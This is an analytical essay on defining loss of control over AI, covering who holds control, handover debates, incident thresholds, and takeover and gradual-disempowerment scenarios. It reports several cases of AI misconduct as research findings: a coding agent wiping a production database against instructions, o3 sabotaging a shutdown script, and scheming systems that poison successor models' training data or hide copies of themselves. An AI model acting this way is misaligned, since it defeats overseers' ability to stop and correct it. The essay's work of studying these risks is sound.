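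An organisation can lose control of something and still be able to regain it. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, and the company sharply slowed its hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna had lost control of its service quality but noticed and changed course, while customers with unusual problems had no way to correct the service themselves.

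States have the widest range of means of control, but most don't make the models their citizens use. Chin and colleagues report an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models. A government can order a company based in its own country to change its model, but other governments may only be able to restrict the product or stop buying it, which also deprives their own hospitals and offices of it.

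The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase "outside of anyone's control", which doesn't specify who holds control. By that wording, control is lost only when no one has it. A stolen model that thieves can direct as they like is still under someone's control. The report's table of contents lists criminal activity separately, under malicious use, while loss of control is under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy are under systemic risks.

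### When a group can hold control

Only something that can have goals can be in control, and it isn't obvious that a group can have any. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups can. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about the world, desires about how it should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd at a bus stop doesn't, even if everyone wants the same bus.

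Keeping a group's views consistent is difficult. Suppose three directors must decide whether to stop an AI agent. They all agree that the company should stop it if and only if both the agent has exceeded its limits and exceeding them is reason enough to stop it.

| | Has it exceeded its limits? | Is that reason enough? | Should the company stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
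| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for stopping the agent and a majority refuses to stop it. List and Pettit proved that, on connected questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views, give all members equal weight, treat all questions alike and always produce complete, consistent group views. A group has to give up at least one of these conditions. The board could, for example, give up treating all questions alike by voting only on the two reasons and letting the results settle the conclusion. It would then stop the agent, although only Ana wanted to.

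A group can therefore be in control even when its members are not. Chin and colleagues warn that when an organisation adopts AI-generated strategies as its own goals, its stated aims can drift away from its values without any single decision being clearly wrong. The organisation could still have consistent views, act on them and beat its competitors. By List and Pettit's test it would still be an agent, and it might be very much in control, even if no person in it had chosen its aims.

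Humanity is a much weaker candidate for agency. Chin and colleagues say it has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. They still count it as a holder because they let observers infer a group's goals from its behaviour. They treat the field of mathematics the same way, since it pursues new theorems although nobody set it that goal. List and Pettit's account is stricter because it requires a group's attitudes to fit together well enough for the group to act on them.

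Humanity has sometimes come close to meeting that standard on a single issue. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer gradually began to recover. A warning that humanity will lose control may mean that people will no longer be able to act together in this way, or that most people will lose control over their own lives. Neither meaning requires humanity to be a single agent. The two losses are different, because the world could lose its ability to make treaties while most people went on running their own affairs.

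### A refusal on the developer's orders

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a burglar would open a particular lock, and it refuses because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The developer controls how the chatbot responds, and the novelist can't override that. If she never had a chatbot that would answer, she is no worse off than before, and she may still be able to finish her chapter by asking a locksmith. The refusal also makes her neighbour, who owns that type of lock, slightly safer.

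If the developer wanted the chatbot to help novelists but its training went wrong, the novelist would see the same refusal, but the developer would also have failed to get what it wanted. She couldn't tell from the refusal alone whether the developer intended it. She would need to know the developer's rules for the model, and so would an outside investigator before calling the refusal a loss of the developer's control.

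### A coup with obedient AI

A developer's control over its AI systems does not protect others if the developer is the threat. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. In the past, anyone who wanted to take or keep power by force needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do the helpers' work could remove that check. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier: systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

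In such a coup, the AI might never disobey the people directing it. They would have more control than any previous ruler, and nearly everyone else would have lost most of theirs. The state would still exist and might get its orders carried out better than before, so even "the state lost control" could be false. Defining loss of control as a system being outside anyone's control would therefore exclude this kind of coup.

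One reader in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* remarked that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, because the systems would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked. The same discussion contains an argument that the plotters might then lose power to the AI. They would have to trust it to seize power for them and couldn't easily use humans to check it, so a misaligned system would have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself. Control could then pass from many people to a few, and finally to no human at all.

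Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties and spreading access to powerful capabilities among several parties. These measures are meant to limit how much control any one holder has, including the head of the company that built the model. Chin and colleagues report a related view from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that self-control is usually good but that control over others, as in slavery, is not. More control is therefore not always better, and a safeguard that increases one holder's control should be checked for its effect on everyone else's.

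### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A legal dispute in the United States began when a developer and the state disagreed over who could limit a model's use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

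On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation, made on a different legal basis, was unlawful.

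In many accounts of loss of control, the control to preserve is a developer's ability to correct, restrict or withdraw its model. For a military commander who depends on the model, that ability means a private supplier could change or withdraw it during an operation. If the Pentagon received a copy that Anthropic could no longer change or withdraw, the state would gain control and the developer would lose it. Whether an auditor recorded this as a loss of control would depend on whose control was being assessed.

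The citizens' position is less clear. Anthropic's condition on surveillance would have protected them from one use of state power, but they never elected Anthropic to set limits on their government. The appeals court didn't have to decide who should have final authority, because the case was about whether the department had acted lawfully.

### When people hand over control willingly

In these cases, people kept or gained control at someone else's expense, but in November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever choose to give control to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent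 systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" are ones where "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.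 I don't believe him*, calls handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Amodei remarks that Mills quotes mostly concern particular fields, and she notes that he also expects people to want to keep many decisions for themselves, including some that AI would make better. These remarks fit his distinction fairly well, although an AI that made every life-critical decision would be governing a good part of society.

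Whether a handover is a loss of control depends first on whether people can reverse it. In the invented city, the council authorised AI agents to decide 35 matters. If the council can take those matters back next month and run them competently, it has delegated the decisions but kept control, because control is an ability. Otherwise it has lost control of them, even though it agreed to the handover.

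Mills reports that supporters of handover cite self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars have a better safety record than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less or not at all. This is a good argument for delegating decisions but a weaker one for giving up the power to take them back, because the safety record could change, and voters who discovered a fault would want to get the cars off the road.

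A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary for a "handback" but probably insufficient, because the larger risk is that they atrophy. People can therefore keep the right to take back decisions they have delegated but lose the ability to do so, without anyone deciding that the delegation should be permanent.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than delegation in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. He also wants their values to change as they reflect. Human values change through reflection too, and an AI that could never correct a moral mistake would be dangerous. But people who agreed to the handover would have judged only the systems' values at the time, and might find the later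 ones appalling. Unless they could withdraw, their original consent would commit them to almost any values the systems later adopted.

The other question is whose consent counts. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes visions of a benevolent AI that directs civilisation, and finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity plays in them. Connor Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, and says that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Even if everyone at every AI company agreed, they could give away only their own control. Unanimous consent from eight billion people is unattainable, so the realistic alternative is some form of majority decision. A majority decision can justify a revocable arrangement, because those who voted against it can campaign to reverse it, but it is a much weaker justification for an irrevocable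 one, which also binds people not yet born.

Resignation can look like consent as well. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option after superintelligence. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a Harvard lecture that people in the industry agree on such a future because they think it is inevitable, which is different from thinking it good. People who go along with a handover because they see no alternative haven't chosen it in the sense that would make it voluntary.

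Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that there may be no good alternative to handover once superintelligence exists. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed is not building superintelligent AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman partly agree. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they are right, people have to decide about handover before building such a system, because afterwards they may be unable to refuse it.

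### The developer or humanity as the unit

For a regulator, the developer is the most convenient holder of control because it has a name, an address and staff who can retrain, restrict or withdraw a closed model. An inspector can give it a clear duty, such as stopping a deployed model within ten minutes, and time its engineers doing it. Statutes also tend to name holders of this kind, such as providers and deployers. But a developer can pass every such test while other people end up worse off, and the leaders of a coup might pass the same test by stopping their AI in ten seconds.

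The case for treating humanity as the holder of control is that people fear humanity losing it. Few of those who worry about superintelligence would feel safe just because a company could still direct it. But nobody can inspect humanity or give it a duty, and many people with different interests can claim to speak for it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement by Altman and Brockman, promises to preserve "humanity's control over its own future" and looks at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses. These lenses can favour different holders. If one country gets far ahead in AI, it gains control of its affairs, but people in other countries may lose control of theirs.

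Duties have to fall on someone who can carry them out, so many tests of control should apply to developers, but the tests should also cover what happens to other people. A warning that "humanity" will lose control is easier to check if it specifies which people would lose control of what. For example, it could specify whether voters could still remove a government whose police were AI systems, or whether a patient could still get a doctor to reconsider a machine's decision. The inspector's test would need a harder version for developers, in which engineers have to stop the model while their own chief executive is ordering it to continue.

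## When control counts as lost

If an inspector gives a developer ten minutes to stop its model and the developer takes eleven, it fails. But the inspector could have chosen a different time limit, or a criterion other than time. Another inspector might pass the same developer because the model did no damage in the extra minute, or fail it because the model had ignored an instruction an hour earlier.

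Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding agent that wiped an entire production database (the live data that a service runs on) despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. Regaining control of the agent was simple. Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on what the threshold measures, and it could measure at least six different things.

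| Measure | Question | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from instructions | Did the system do something people had told it not to do? | Yes |
| Failure to stop | Did it carry on after people tried to stop it? | No sign of this |
| Severity | How many people did it harm, and how badly? | Far below a national emergency |
| Duration | How long did people lack control? | Probably not long |
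| Cost of recovery | What did it take to regain control? | Little |
| Irreversibility | Was control gone for good? | No |

Other industries differ in which of these measures they use. Stix and colleagues found that aviation authorities use "loss of control" for an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, which the crew may correct within seconds. Nuclear regulators use the term for a runaway chain reaction, but also for a missing radioactive source that may not have hurt anyone.

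Of the six, failure to stop is the closest to control as an ability, but whether people fail depends on which means of stopping they try. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which a script was set to shut down a model's computing environment mid-task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Some models did so even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. When the script failed, the researchers still had other ways to end the run, and they ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment.

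Irreversibility can refer to the harm or to the loss of control. If the database had no backup, its owners permanently lost the data, even though they easily regained control of the agent. Conversely, a program that copies itself from computer to computer might be impossible to eradicate yet do almost no damage.

### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

In the best-known definitions, whether control counts as lost depends on how hard it is to regain. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as Stix and colleagues quote it, required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

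The 2026 wording also covers cases where people know exactly how to regain control but doing so would cause terrible harm. Suppose an AI system has spread through the computers that run a region's power grid, and engineers are sure that a month without electricity would stop it. Under the 2025 wording, someone could argue that the engineers haven't lost control because they know how to regain it, but the 2026 wording plainly counts this as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older definition left this kind of case open.

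The change also seems to exclude some cases. Suppose a bank's AI agents evade every attempt to stop them for three days, until an engineer finds a fix that takes a minute. The bank had no clear path to regaining control during that time, but the fix cost almost nothing. Whether a path is clear depends on what people know at the time, while the cost of recovery may emerge only later. The 2025 wording is therefore easier to apply during an incident, and the 2026 wording is easier to apply afterwards. Applying the 2026 wording still requires deciding how much counts as "extremely costly", and for whom. A $50 million recovery could bankrupt a small company but would be a tiny share of a national budget.

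The older wording is still in use. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, kept "no clear path to regaining control". This probably isn't a deliberate disagreement with the safety report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and the Consensus describes itself as a complement to the report.

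The two documents also cover different kinds of loss. The safety report's section on loss of control covers only active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, and leaves passive loss partly to its section on human autonomy. The Singapore definition includes people passively ceding control, and the Consensus adds that people could lose control gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The older wording suits these gradual cases better, because a society that has slowly handed its institutions to AI may have no idea how to take them back long before anyone can estimate the cost of doing so.

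In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on whether people can regain control. As Stix and colleagues quote it, control is lost when human oversight fails "to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". If an agent began shutting down power stations and operators stopped it after an hour, that could count as loss of control under RAND's definition but not under the safety report's, because the operators regained control quickly and easily.

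The deleted database doesn't count as a loss of control under any of these tests, although it would under a literal reading of the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Recovery-based thresholds also conflict with how people normally use the words. A driver who skids on ice and straightens out two seconds later did lose control of the car, but if an easy recovery means there was no loss, we have no name for what happened in those two seconds. It seems clearer to count control as lost when people can no longer direct or stop a system within a stated time, and to describe separately how recoverable the loss is.

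### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues also defined grades of loss of control, which they derived from existing literature. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning detailed stories or arguments about how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so the researchers kept each scenario that reasonably fitted at least one of four published definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

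They graded the scenarios by two qualities. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. The grades are:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, costing less than about $1.4 billion.
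- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, but it used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues adopted the $1 billion figure, the highest of the assessment's economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation.

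To plot the scenarios on a graph, they converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, slightly more than the paper's estimate for human extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the costs differ so widely, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The logarithm of $1.4 billion is about 9.146, and the logarithm of the maximum is about 14.740. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.620, so the $1.4 billion line falls at 62.

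The line is at $1.4 billion, and the top of the scale is about 390,000 times higher, so a score of 62 doesn't mean that an event is 62% as bad as extinction. The score also depends on where the scale starts. If 0 stood for $1 million instead of $1, the same line would fall at 36.

Applying the formula to the cost estimates gives these scores:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 |
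| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause long blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| A biological attack has the effect of another COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an automated economy, causing a depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
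| A pandemic kills between a quarter and a third of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. The cost estimates are rough. For paralysed infrastructure, Stix and colleagues calculated what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would each have cost if they had hit the whole United States as hard as the areas they struck, then averaged the results, $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged an older estimate of $600 trillion and the world's total wealth, $487 trillion. They give the lowest cost on the graph as $30 billion in a footnote, but the lowest in their appendix is $3 billion. The grades are so wide that none of this changes a scenario's grade.

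More seriously, Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes and all 12 points on the graph fall on one diagonal line. They acknowledge that the two qualities can differ, but say that they found persistence hard to cost separately and consider the two roughly equivalent for these scenarios. Their own examples suggest that the two are not equivalent. The email assistant does little harm to each person, but years pass before everyone notices the pattern. In the worst pandemic, a vaccine might arrive within months or years. The pandemic is far more severe but not obviously harder to interrupt, yet it scores 96 for persistence and the assistant scores 66.

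Stix and colleagues' treatment of disempowerment is also a problem. They exclude it because of its "uncertain nature", but one of their four extinction scenarios comes from an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung about permanent disempowerment, which he defines as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of this, so they assigned the scenario the economic cost of extinction. Suppose instead that people survived in comfort under AI systems they could never overrule. The economy might grow faster than before, and the estimated cost could be zero. The formula would then rank this outcome below any small economic loss, even though humanity had permanently lost control of its future, because people can lose control without suffering economic harm.

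Because all 12 scenarios fall above the $1.4 billion line, Stix and colleagues also infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events such as the deleted database. This inference is weak because they had selected works on the threats that future AI might pose, and such works tend to describe catastrophes whether or not the term also covers smaller events. A high threshold has to be justified by its purpose instead.

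### When recovery is impossible

The 2026 safety report's definition of loss of control covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher separates the two because they call for different preparations. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering, but if it would be impossible, only prevention can help. His "impossible" category is broader than Apollo's strict grade because it includes futures in which humanity survives but stays marginalised indefinitely.

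Preparation can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that will not run autonomous systems without cryptographic authorisation, and physical switches that let people shut down power plants quickly. Other preparations, such as more secure supplies of food and medicine, reduce the harm from a shutdown.

The 2026 threshold therefore depends on the people as well as the AI. Imagine the same rogue system spreads through two countries. In one, hospitals have generators and shops can take cash, so the government cuts the power for a week and removes the system with limited harm. In the other, a week without power would kill thousands. Only the second country has lost control by the 2026 definition. That is reasonable if control is an ability that people have, but it means nobody can tell whether control has been lost just by studying the system's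 behaviour.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, in which control fails because of dependence on AI or interactions too fast for people to follow. Incidents of either kind fall into three classes of severity, according to the response they justify:

- **Class 0:** closer monitoring or isolation of particular systems, up to disrupting a single data centre.
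- **Class 1:** restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as cutting off networks or groups of data centres.
- **Class 2:** widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

Below these is "sub-LOC", which covers failures that leave a straightforward way back to full control, such as the deleted database. The boundary with Class 0 is blurred, however, because Class 0 includes incidents that developers can trivially stop without outside help. Gruetzemacher's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly, and it is hard to see how that could be true of such incidents.

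In Gruetzemacher's account of recovery, an AI system that people have contained might have hidden copies of itself on phones and home computers, ready to restart when the restrictions end. Officials could wrongly believe for weeks that they were back in control. Any threshold based on duration, such as 24 hours without control, therefore also needs a rule for deciding when control has been regained.

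### Six warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They list seven signs that loss of control may be approaching: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an aim that nobody intended) and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends mainly on where these signs appear and how often.

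| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or everyday use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies pointing to the same sign, or isolated incidents in everyday use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more signs together, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
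| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections that no longer work and large-scale harm, or a system successfully pursuing its own aims with cascading effects |

The scheme also sets a threshold above which people can no longer restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures. This is close to the safety report's description of regaining control as "extremely costly".

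Levels 1 to 3 mostly measure how much evidence of trouble people have found, not how much control they have left. If a government doubled its investigators, they would probably find more incidents, and the level could rise even though the AI systems hadn't changed. More worryingly, systems that hide their behaviour well could keep the level low even if people were losing control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven signs have appeared in experiments, academic research and everyday use. By their descriptions, that would mean at least Level 2. The deleted database was an incident in everyday use, so it could also count towards Level 2, but only if it was classed under one of the seven signs. The nearest is goal misgeneralisation, and an investigator would have to find out why the agent deleted the data to establish that.

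### False alarms and late alarms

A low threshold produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that people will "cry wolf" over events like the deleted database, and that the public will then dismiss loss of control as speculation. With a high threshold, people may recognise the loss only when they can do little about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond.

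In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

How sure people need to be that an alarm is real depends on what they will do in response. If pausing a company's AI agents costs $2 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss in a real emergency, the pause is worth it whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.2%. The company could therefore accept up to 499 false alarms for every real one. In practice it could tolerate fewer, since its staff would start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. If the only remedy left is to cut off a region's electricity, which costs $200 billion and would prevent a $400 billion loss, the government should be more than 50% sure before it acts.

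For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash, which people can reset quickly after a false alarm. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 shutdowns, which need very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level because a mistaken shutdown could itself be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly, which makes this most drastic remedy the most likely to be used too late.

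No single threshold can suit both a pause that disrupts little and a national blackout. The Singapore Consensus says that risk thresholds can serve as early warnings or as red lines, and these two uses call for different measures. Departures from instructions make good early warnings because they are common and people can notice them while there is still time to act. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". The deleted database can therefore be an important warning even if nobody calls it a loss of control.

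Irreversibility describes well what people most want to avoid, but it is a poor warning sign. If control can't be regained, finding that out doesn't help. People usually can't confirm it in advance, because a failed attempt to regain control shows only that one method didn't work. A warning has to depend on something people can observe earlier, such as how long operators take to stop a system.

It is hardest to tell when control has been lost if it slips away slowly. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened and the damage hasn't yet appeared. For example, a bank that relies on a lending model would have to decide beforehand how many loans its staff must still be able to assess without the model, and check every year that they can, while enough of them remember how.

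## What takeover and gradual disempowerment scenarios assume

Two common warnings about AI, takeover and gradual disempowerment, make different assumptions about the world before people lose control. In takeover scenarios, AI systems seize power from people who are trying to keep it. These scenarios mostly start with working human institutions, such as companies that can withdraw a product and governments that can enforce a ban, and describe how AI systems get past them. In gradual disempowerment scenarios, human influence declines slowly as AI replaces human participation, until people have handed over so much that they can no longer take it back. A bank whose staff slowly forget how to judge a loan is a small example. These scenarios assume only that institutions, good or bad, have so far been unable to run without people.

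### Takeover, premise by premise

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the takeover argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. The labels below come from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

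| Premise | Claim | What it assumes about control |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | Nothing yet, though "power" means whatever brings power today |
| Incentives | There will be strong reasons to build and deploy them | People decide whether to do so |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | Developers cannot fully choose a system's aims, and may miss the fault before release |
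| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage in total | Some people have lost control of some systems |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | People's attempts to stop it fail |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | The lost power was needed for a good future |

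Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, which lets him multiply the probabilities. If each premise had a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 4.7%. His own estimate was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Thorstad restates the premises without these conditions, which matters most for the fifth. Someone might think it very unlikely that AI will ever disempower humanity, but much more likely if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage against their makers' wishes.

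Carlsmith's argument has two thresholds that are far apart. The first, a loss of $1 trillion in the fourth premise, is about 700 times the $1.4 billion at which *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, separates deviation from loss of control. People have already lost control at that point by the *Playbook*'s measure, but in Carlsmith's argument humanity can still recover, and the fifth premise is about whether it does.

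Carlsmith's baseline is the unusual degree of deliberate control humans have over their surroundings, as shown by Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. He defines power as roughly anything, such as money or useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. People can have a great deal of this kind of power, and lose it, without humanity ever having acted as one agent.

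In a footnote he also counts nations and corporations as human agents, because people make up a central part of them, and adds that this doesn't make them harmless. By this rule, humans still have power if a company takes it from citizens, but not if an AI system takes it from the company. The rule gets harder to apply as companies automate. A firm with five human directors and ten thousand AI workers might or might not count as human, so a takeover argument that starts from a world full of such firms has a less certain baseline of human control than one that starts from 2021.

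The assumption that institutions work is clearest where Carlsmith explains why he concentrates on systems that seek power. Other AI systems might do a lot of harm, but they wouldn't resist being stopped, so he thinks people would be much more likely to notice and stop the harm before it became an existential catastrophe. He compares this with contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The comparison works if someone notices the problem, has the authority to act and wants to. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment doubt that these conditions would hold, and think people could fail to correct a problem even when no machine resists them.

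Carlsmith says he isn't assuming that humans should always keep power, only that they would want to avoid disempowerment imposed by systems they have lost control of. His argument therefore wouldn't cover a handover of power that people agreed to, at least while they could still reverse it.

### Takeover from inside an AI company

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a takeover route that begins with the AI systems that do a company's research. AI companies already use AI heavily for research and engineering, and their leaders have spoken of automating individual researchers by 2028. The map covers a highly capable system that does this work, has aims its developer didn't intend, and is prone to scheming, which means pursuing those aims covertly. The system passes its misalignment on to its successors, perhaps by altering the data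 the company uses to train the next model. Each successor is more capable than the last, and eventually the developer can't control them.

In this scenario, the company loses control first. The implied baseline is the control it had when its own researchers and engineers did the work. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the system acts perfectly or always escapes detection, so the company has a real chance to catch it. The map covers only actions that an AI system carries out without human help. A manager who stops reading the test results because they have been fine for two years might make these actions easier, but that neglect isn't one of the mapped routes.

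The map defines loss of control as humans who "no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts". It doesn't specify how long the loss must last or how severe it must be, though Stix and colleagues' scales for persistence and severity could supply both. The word "impacts" is also broad. A developer might lose control of a model that then does nothing outside the company's computers. Chin and colleagues point out that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without making clear how. For automated research, an explanation would need to include how the model gets out of the company's computers, what it acquires and why nobody takes back what it acquired.

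### Slower failures

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two less abrupt failures in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. In the first failure, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and this leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

Suppose an education ministry wants children to understand the world but judges schools by exam results. Teachers under pressure to raise results still know what the exams leave out, and some teach it anyway. An AI system that plans every lesson to raise results might drop that material. The ministry would then meet its target each year while children understood less. The baseline here is a world in which people can still pursue some aims they can't measure, because those who do the work understand those aims. It can't be a world in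 which institutions pursued what people really wanted, because ministries chased bad targets long before AI.

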